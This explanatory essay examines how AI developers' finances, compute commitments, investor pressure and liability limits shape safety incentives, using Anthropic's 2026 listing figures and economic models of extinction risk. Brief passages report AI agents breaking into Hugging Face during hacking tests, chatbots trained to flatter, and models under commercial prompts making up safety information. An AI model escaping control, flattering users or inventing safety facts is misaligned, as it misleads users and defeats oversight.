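# How AI's economic value shapes whether advanced AI helps or harms humanity

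## How could AI's economic value decide whether it helps or harms people?

General-purpose AI systems are computer models that can write, program, analyse data and carry out tasks in many fields. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable ones. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Investors commit such sums because they expect to make a profit. The question is whether the money to be made from advanced AI makes a good outcome for people more or less likely.

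AI's economic value can decide whether it helps or harms people only if the outcome is still open. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of disaster is not fixed. It depends, he says, on which safeguards developers put in place, how carefully they train and test a model, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He has a company to promote, but this part of his argument is hard to fault. Businesses with payrolls and shareholders make most of these decisions.

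### What counts as help, and what counts as harm

Some of the benefits are already here. The drug maker Novo Nordisk told Kahn that a system using Anthropic's model Claude had cut the time it takes to compile a clinical trial report from 12–15 weeks to 10–15 minutes. This is the company's own figure, but faster reports may bring new drugs to patients sooner. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and other molecular structures. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an overview by a careers charity, mentions it alongside Claude Code, which lets people who cannot program build software by describing what they want. This makes software cheaper for many of them, who would otherwise have had to pay a programmer or go without.

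The harms are more varied, and the most obvious is misuse. Cybersecurity researchers say somebody used Claude to steal Mexican government data, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. AI can also cause harm by accident. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

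AI systems can also escape human control. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Agents are programs that use a model to act over many steps with little supervision. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the case to argue that regulators may never hear of similar incidents unless they interpret the European rules broadly.

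AI may concentrate power in a few hands. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, already underlie applications in health care, finance and education that affect billions of people. 80,000 Hours argues that a group with a vast AI workforce would no longer need other people's cooperation to get its way. People may also lose their livelihoods. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant for doctors, which could give each doctor more time to listen to patients, or could lead a practice's managers to give one doctor five times the patients and fire the other four.

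Catastrophic risk is the chance of the most severe harms from AI, which are mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. The size of this risk matters a good deal to the argument about AI's economic value.

### Speed, direction and care

The essay on the doctor's assistant attributes the difference between those two futures to market incentives, since the technology is the same in both. These incentives can change how fast developers make AI more capable, which products they build, and how much care they take over testing and safeguards.

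The speed of AI progress matters partly because it determines how long people have to prepare for very capable systems and to adjust after they arrive. 80,000 Hours points out that governments took around 50 years to get from the first scientific warnings about global warming to the Paris Agreement, a pace that would be far too slow if AI remade the economy in ten. Going slowly also harms people. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about losing a father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, but still calls on developers to slow down so that the work of preventing harm can keep up.

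Direction is about what gets built. Developers could train chatbots to tell users unwelcome truths, and Schneier on Security complains that they train them to flatter instead, because flattery pleases users. Amodei told Kahn something similar about advertising: a company that earns money from people's attention has a reason to make its product addictive. (Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so the point is also a convenient one for him.)

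Care covers testing a model before release, securing it, and being willing to delay. It is the hardest of these for outsiders to see, because a skipped test has no visible effect until something goes wrong.

People who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes talking about different channels through which its economic value affects people. Schneier on Security argues that society should steer AI towards public benefit and not try to slow it, while Amodei wants it slower. Both could be right about the channel they have in mind, and the same money may well improve outcomes through one channel while worsening them through another.

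Suppose a developer has just finished a model and can afford to turn it into only one product. A companion app for teenagers, funded by advertising, could launch in a month. A prescribing assistant for hospitals would take eight months, including six for testing, but a hospital chain offers a contract worth three times as much. The developer builds the assistant because it pays more. Most people would say this is a better direction for development. The developer also takes more care, at least to prevent wrong doses, which hospitals know how to check for. But the contract also lets the company borrow for a larger data centre, so its next, more capable model arrives a year earlier. The hospital chain has no reason to check whether that model could help someone design a virus.

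Now suppose a competitor offers the hospitals the same assistant in five months. The product is as worthwhile as before, but the developer cuts testing from six months to three to match the competitor's date.

### Four terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. For example, when a factory empties dye into a river, the fishing village downstream loses its catch. The danger from the virus is an externality of the hospital contract, because neither the hospitals nor the developer would bear most of it.

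The safety tax is whatever a developer loses in money, time or performance by making a system safer. Similarly, a haulage firm loses time when it fits speed limiters to its lorries. In the hospital case, the tax was a six-month wait, which the hospitals were willing to accept until somebody offered them a shorter one.

A race is a contest in which the reward for being first or ahead is so large that each developer gains by moving faster than it otherwise would. Two newspapers are in a similar race when both print a rumour without checking it because the first to publish will get the sales.

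Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A bank has the same problem with people when it pays staff for every account they open and then discovers thousands of accounts that no customer wanted. The definition covers only the goals of developers and users, so a perfectly aligned system used by a fraudster is a better tool for fraud.

### The case that profit pays for safety

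The hopeful view is that buyers will pay for alignment because it is part of a product's quality. A company that lets an AI system handle its payroll or patient records needs that system to follow instructions, keep secrets and not make things up, and will pay extra for one that does. Kahn found some support for this among Anthropic's customers. An executive at the software company Salesforce told him that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors.

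The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that organisations hand over important work in stages, trusting a system with large tasks only after it has worked reliably on small ones. A system that takes commands too literally, or ignores them, fails long before it could do much damage. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. Their best example is the self-driving car. Waymo, which deployed its cars conservatively, had the best safety record and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, and Uber eventually sold its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety contributed to these results.

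Competition does not necessarily weaken companies' incentive to invest in safety. Using a formal model of the AI supply chain, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that rival firms building products on someone else's model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, although the supplier of the underlying model may invest too little. Large potential profits can even make a company more careful, because an owner who expects to profit from AI for decades has a lot to lose from a disaster that turns the public against it.

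The car example is weaker than it looks as a case for relying on markets alone. Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the role of regulation and want it to fill the gaps that markets leave. They also give social media as a counter-example, where pressure from TikTok led competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms and market forces arguably failed to align revenue with social benefit. One difference, they suggest, is that a car crash has an obvious cause. Researchers still disagree about how social media feeds affect people.

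### The case that profit leaves the largest risks to others

Buyers do pay for reliability, but the people AI endangers are often not the buyers. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure because companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of AI's harms fall on third parties. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or a scam. A scammer can therefore be satisfied with the product even though it helps harm other people.

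A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to one that does not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that a young company that fails to grow as promised can lose its investors, and then it probably shuts down or passes to owners who will push harder for growth. If that is right, leaders' good intentions do not help much, because the leaders who have them are likely to lose their companies. In remarks reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Amodei said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes things harder still. This is a first-hand account of the safety tax, though Amodei also has an interest in appearing to bear it.

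Markets usually correct carelessness after an accident, when customers leave, the company shrinks or fails, and the surviving companies learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is little consolation if the company is so large that its collapse also destroys civilisation. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so once the damage from a disaster exceeds that value, any further damage costs its owners nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes the bleakest view and calls the current competition for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

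Some people think commercial incentives can both encourage and undermine AI safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says there may be some profit in safe AI but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation. Amodei says Anthropic set out to get companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top", but he now also writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

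### What evidence would favour each view

Much of the evidence that people cite fits both the hopeful and the pessimistic view. A company that wins customers with a reliable chatbot shows that customers pay for reliability, which nobody disputes. The views differ about dangers that no customer would notice. The hopeful view would gain support if developers kept paying to guard against those dangers while their rivals did not, and kept their market share, or if businesses dropped a supplier after an incident that hurt only third parties. The pessimistic view would gain support if testing periods shrank whenever a competitor released something, or if companies weakened their safety promises once keeping them became expensive.

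*The Missing Red Line* (2026) gives some support to both views. It tested eight frontier models with commercial goals written into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. By the study's own scoring, six of the eight failed catastrophically in 17 to 41% of scenarios, for example by making up safety information or dismissing serious health risks. A business's commercial goals can therefore override a model's safety training. But Claude Opus 4.5, also a commercial product, had no such failures. The more important question here is whether customers rewarded Anthropic for that, which the experiment did not show.

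Surveys are weaker evidence. In one survey cited by the insurance paper, 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should be a higher or much higher priority. The paper presents this as a sign of systematic underinvestment, but the survey only measures opinion, and researchers in most fields would like more research.

It is also unclear which dangers companies neglect. On the pessimistic view, they would be expected to fix the everyday failures that customers see and do too little about remote disasters. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of focusing too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, the simple version of the pessimistic view needs some revision, at least for Anthropic.

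Much also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that 80,000 Hours reports, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparable. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. If the probability is zero, the remaining problem is a familiar kind, like steamboats or meatpacking in the nineteenth century, where companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Relying on a market that corrects safety problems only after accidents is much harder to defend if the probability is 3%, or even 0.38%.

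## How does heavy investment turn into pressure to build and sell faster?

Frontier developers sign contracts for computing power years before they know what they will earn from it. They owe most of the money whether or not customers turn up, so they need sales to keep growing, and much of that growth comes from releasing better models. The strength of this pressure depends on how large the bills are and how much money the company has in reserve. Outsiders have been able to check both for Anthropic since autumn 2026, when it had to publish its accounts to sell shares.

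### How much money is going in

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expect their capital expenditure to total $720–740 billion in 2026. This is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated the total from the companies' guidance at the end of October.

Most of these companies now spend more cash than they generate. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their investments. A year later they were about $45 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Only Microsoft still had cash left over. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*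 (2026).

Frontier developers earn far less than this. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). These figures come from its prospectus (Form S-1), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but accountants usually review quarterly figures without auditing them in full.

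OpenAI's figures are much less certain. A source told Reuters in October that the company had told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that it projected $70 billion by the end of the year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats the claim and notes that OpenAI declined to comment.

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It can overstate yearly revenue for a seasonal business, such as an ice-cream van that multiplies its July takings by twelve. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). A company growing this fast may well earn more than its run rate over the following year, but it has not yet earned that amount.

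Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, proposed selling 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. Strong demand raised the sale to 980 million shares at $83. The sale brought in $81.34 billion, with $79.38 billion going to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately.

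Anthropic's listing was the largest on record. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal. By 3 December the share price had risen to $121.04, making the company worth $1.62 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026).

The accounts also show a net loss of $104 billion over nine months. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that about $94.3 billion of this is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. When the company's value rose, the recorded cost of honouring the notes rose too, but no cash left the company. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, about 3% of revenue.

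### How a contract becomes a deadline

Developers have to book computing power early because data centres take years to build and latecomers pay more. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). When it ran short in the third quarter, it secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multiyear contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic named this as a primary cause of its operating loss.

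A developer usually has to pay for the computing capacity it has booked. In September, Reuters examined an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some contracts are easier to leave. The May version of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX let either side end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026). The companies have since enlarged that deal to about $3.1 billion a month.

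Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time. Most of them pay for what they use, so they can send fewer requests to Claude and more to a competitor without canceling anything.

To keep those customers and find new ones, a developer needs to release good models soon enough. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then rose by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and to an impressive competitor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reportedly told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra's launch. This evidence is not conclusive, since business customers may also use less AI in summer and OpenAI was trying to raise money.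 But one would expect a link between releases and revenue when customers can switch this easily.

Anthropic could make large profits if it stopped developing new models. Answering customers' requests cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use. Those profits would last only until competitors released something clearly better, so Anthropic keeps spending on the next model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

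Fixed payments also make waiting more expensive. A developer that has borrowed to build a data centre pays for the chips during every month of extra testing, even if the new model isn't earning anything. Training another model, however, costs little extra if the chips would otherwise sit idle.

### Bills and reserves at Anthropic and OpenAI

As of 10 November, Anthropic had disclosed about $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

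At October's pace, Anthropic takes in $81 billion a year, which is more than its $70.7 billion computing bill for the coming year. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only about $68 billion, less than the computing bill alone, but that figure uses sales from a quarter that has already passed. Anthropic could also pay the entire bill out of savings and have $61 billion left.

The $900 billion total says little about the pressure in any one year, because the payments run until 2045. Anthropic expects to spend $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's bill from that figure gives a rough schedule:

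| Period | Committed spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's computing bills will be hardest to pay from 2028 to 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58% of its revenue on computing. To cover $117 billion a year with the same share of its revenue, it would need to bring in about $200 billion a year, two and a half times October's pace. The bill will probably be higher, since Anthropic has another $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

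How urgent this is depends heavily on how much cash Anthropic has. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. The share sale and private placement add about $105 billion before fees, for a total of roughly $237 billion in cash.

If Anthropic's sales stayed at October's pace and its non-computing costs stayed at their third-quarter level of about $31 billion a year, it would have $50 billion a year from sales to spend on computing. Its reserves would cover the rest of its computing bills until about the end of 2030. If sales halved overnight, the money would still last into 2029. This rough calculation leaves out any new contracts, but it suggests that Anthropic's bills alone will not force it to rush out a model in 2027.

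Anthropic can afford some delay. Amodei says the company recently delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026). Its committed payments over six weeks come to about $8 billion, or around 3% of its reserves, and it can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

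Shareholders may be a more immediate source of pressure than suppliers. Anthropic's $1.62 trillion valuation was about 20 times October's annualised sales, which makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. Investors can't order the founders to hurry, because the founders control most shareholder votes, but they can sell their shares. Anthropic's employees own shares too. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but much of the rest is locked up for as long as 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027. A delay that uses up 3% of the company's cash could also reduce the value of an engineer's shares by the price of a house.

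Borrowing would make the pressure harder to escape, because lenders expect repayment on fixed dates, while shareholders can wait for a return. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC Anthropic would like to use debt at some point.

Outsiders can't do the same calculation for OpenAI. The company submitted its prospectus confidentially and may not list until 2027, so there is no public filing to check its projected cash burn (how much more it expects to spend than it takes in). Its $1 trillion of infrastructure deals is about 20 times the annualised revenue it reportedly had in October 2026, while Anthropic's commitments are about 11 times its own annualised revenue. On this crude comparison OpenAI is under more pressure, but its total could include deals that it can cancel or postpone.

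The reports about OpenAI fit a company that needs money and customers quickly. Reuters' sources said it was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's listing. It has also cut prices on its cheaper models to increase their use, and told investors it might cut prices further. At lower prices, a developer must sell more to cover the same fixed costs.

### Suppliers that own shares in their customers

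Some of the money that Amazon invests in Anthropic comes back to Amazon as sales. The arrangement is similar to a brewery lending a landlord the money to open a pub on condition that the pub buys its beer. InterCapital reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the spring of 2026 and then committed up to $25 billion more. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

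*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon's funding for Anthropic includes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If Anthropic expanded more slowly, it would presumably have to wait longer for the money.

Other suppliers have similar ties. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all sell chips or computing power, bought the $26 billion private placement. Amazon and Alphabet each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Capefearadvisors also describes a company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps design those chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt.

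A supplier that owns a stake in a developer has good reason to be patient. If a struggling developer asked to pay late, Amazon would probably agree, because it would lose both a customer and an investment if the developer went bankrupt. This patience could give the developer more time for safety work than a bank would allow.

But the suppliers also want orders, which ordinary shareholders have no reason to care about. If Anthropic trained fewer models and made larger profits, a shareholder might be delighted, but Nvidia would sell it fewer chips.

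The ties also spread financial trouble quickly. Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which cites Amazon's quarterly report. If Anthropic's growth disappointed, Amazon would have to mark the stock down and would lose some of the cloud sales it had planned for. Broadcom might have to repay debts owed by others. Both would then have less to invest, including in developers that had done nothing wrong.

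### Do the buyers get their money back?

All of these contracts rest on a bet that businesses will earn enough from AI to keep paying for it. The best evidence for this is the growth in their spending. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. Existing customers were therefore spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year before, which suggests that they find AI useful.

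AI companies' revenue doesn't show how much their customers gain from AI. Some customers buy it to experiment or because they are afraid of being left behind. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including AI developers that used Claude's answers to train their own models. Sales growth at the cloud companies is also hard to interpret. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% in the third quarter, but some of that money came from AI developers that Amazon has invested in.

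Evidence on profits is thinner. Novo Nordisk now produces trial reports faster, but its figures don't show how much money that makes. Google's managers concede that its AI answers and Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year when Claude came to write most of the company's code, but most of that increase probably reflects demand for Claude rather than the productivity of the people who build it.

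If the returns are poor, customers who pay by use can cut their spending within weeks, but the developers' bills would barely change.

### What would happen if the investment dried up?

Investors were already nervous in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The largest data-centre operators lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results. Yet Bank of America still expects the biggest cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion on capital investment in 2027.

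A serious crash would slow the growth of AI capabilities, at least for a while. Companies would cancel data centres they had not started building, and developers would have to pay for research out of sales. People who think safety work needs more time would welcome this. But the existing chips would still work, and bankrupt owners would sell them cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, the fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and later companies used them to carry cheap internet traffic.

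It is harder to predict what a weakened developer would cut. It could do little about its computing payments, so it would have to save on things it still controlled, such as staff, free access and testing time. Safety researchers cost little next to a $70 billion computing bill, so dismissing them would not rescue a failing company, but releasing a model three months earlier might. Testing time therefore looks more vulnerable than the safety team, especially time spent on dangers that customers would never notice. No frontier developer has been through a serious crash, so there is no direct evidence either way.

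The damage would also hurt some developers more than others. Anthropic has its $237 billion, and Alphabet and Microsoft have profits from search and software, so all three could probably keep training models for years. A developer that depended on its next funding round could not, so it would have the strongest reason to launch something impressive before its money ran out.

A mild crash could be worse for safety than a severe one, because developers would still have the chips to train more capable models but less money and time to test them.

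## Why might a company accept more risk than society would?

Even a developer with plenty of cash may release a model that other people would rather it held back. Its owners receive much of the profit from releasing early, but if the model causes a disaster, most of the losses fall on people who had no say in the decision. The company can therefore expect to gain from a risk that is a terrible bet for everyone else.

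### Who pays for a disaster?

A company takes more care to avoid harming people when the harm also costs it money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists the usual ways this happens: customers stop buying, the company's reputation suffers, regulators fine it, or injured customers win in court. But people who aren't customers can't penalize the company by taking their business elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate images. The person in the picture suffers psychological and social harm, which the price of the software doesn't reflect.

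Those victims could still sue, but they would need to show who was responsible. The developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user may all share the blame. Developers also keep much of their risk management private, which makes it harder to trace an injury to a particular design choice. If a cyberattack shuts down a town's water supply, the residents may never learn which model the attackers used.

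Many harms also appear late, and the previous edition of the same report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns that companies may neglect them for that reason. By the time the damage appears, the managers who approved the release may have retired and the shareholders may have sold their shares.

Even if a court finds the right company in time, limited liability protects the shareholders' other property. Someone who invests $1,000 in Anthropic can lose only that $1,000. A company's private stake, the most that it and its owners can lose if its product causes a disaster, is therefore roughly what the company is worth. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, describes the extreme case, in which developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy but would never have to answer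 for the deaths if it drove humanity extinct.

The outsiders harmed by a company's accident can include its competitors, even careful ones. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

### An invented example

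Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it listed, could release a new model now or test it for another six months. The other figures are invented. Releasing now would earn the company an extra $20 billion (G) and benefit society as a whole, including the company, by $60 billion. It would also add 0.5 percentage points (p) to the chance of a disaster that would cost $50 trillion (H) and wipe out the company's private stake (W).

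For scale, $50 trillion is the value of five million lives at $10 million each. US agencies routinely use figures of about that size in safety decisions, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

The company releases the model because its $20 billion gain exceeds its expected loss, pW, which is 0.5% of $1.5 trillion, or $7.5 billion. Society would rather wait because its $60 billion gain is smaller than its expected loss, pH, which is 0.5% of $50 trillion, or $250 billion. They disagree because the company collects a third of the benefit but bears only 3% of the damage, which requires neither a mistake nor bad intent.

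The company and society would agree if the danger were much smaller or much larger. Society would want to wait whenever the added risk was above 0.12%, while the company would wait only if it was above 1.33%. Between those two levels, going ahead would be better for the company's profits but worse for the public.

A more valuable company has more to lose, but the things that make it more valuable often also increase the reward for releasing AI early. In this example, the company would wait only if its private stake exceeded G/p, or $4 trillion. If AI became twice as profitable, the company might be worth $3 trillion, but it might also gain $40 billion from an early release, which would raise the threshold to $8 trillion.

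The net effect depends on whether the company's value or the reward for an early release grows faster. If investors came to expect decades of steady profits, the company's value might rise to $5 trillion while the reward for an early release stayed at $20 billion, and the company would wait. If customers strongly favored whoever released first, an early release might be worth $60 billion to a company worth $3 trillion. That company would release early unless its value rose to $12 trillion.

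Even a company worth slightly more than $4 trillion would ignore over 90% of the damage. It would rightly withhold the model at a risk of 0.5%, but at 0.3% it would release it, even though society would still lose on average. The example also assumes everyone would know whose model caused the disaster. If there were only an even chance of that, the company's expected loss would fall from $7.5 billion to $3.75 billion.

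### A disaster that nobody can insure

Insurance could in principle make the company count the full damage. A policy that covered the whole $50 trillion would cost at least $250 billion, so a company that had to buy one would not release the model for a gain of $20 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus says that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

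The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is, because companies have good legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong. Nearly a third of the 335-page document consists of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But the claim about insurers is easy to believe. In October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly found only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for 0.0006% of the losses in the hypothetical disaster.

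OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead. That might help pay ordinary claims, but it would not make the company bear more of the losses from a catastrophe, because it could already lose that money. A proper AI insurance market may take a long time to develop. Cyber insurance took about 20 years, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

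### How much extinction risk would society accept?

The invented example adds up dollars, which works badly for extinction because no one would be left to benefit from the money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, people can run advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use makes everyone about 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says these risk figures are "completely made up", so the important result is how the answer changes with the assumptions.

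People should keep taking the risk until a year of life becomes too valuable. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption and calls it v. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. They should stop when v reaches 10, which is the growth rate (10%) divided by the yearly risk (1%).

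How soon that happens depends on how much people value extra wealth. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed ū, however rich people get.

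With γ at 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. People should accept the total chance of extinction over that time, which is about one in three. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should never start, because the threshold would be 10% divided by 2%, or 5, and v is already 6.

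Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people either adopt AI and face the whole risk at once or go on without it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and people may live 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that people should accept.

| γ | 10% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite consumption, 100-year lives | Infinite consumption, 200-year lives |
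|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but doubling people's lifespans justifies a risk of more than one in four, because extra years don't lose their value as extra money does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the 1% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, for a total of 2%. If AI halves that chance of dying, the total falls to 1.5% and the future becomes worth a third more. People should then accept up to a 25% chance of losing it, even if AI makes nobody richer.

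Jones's result assumes that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also considers only a single gamble and leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system, which he says may be the best choice. Someone who wants to live to 200 has good reason to wait a few years while the system is tested.

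In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a similar model and reach a much more cautious answer. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with AI that takes over all important decisions and raises growth to 30%. If people discount the future by 3% a year and γ is 2, they should accept an immediate extinction risk of only about one in 100,000, but if γ is 1, they should accept a 45% risk.

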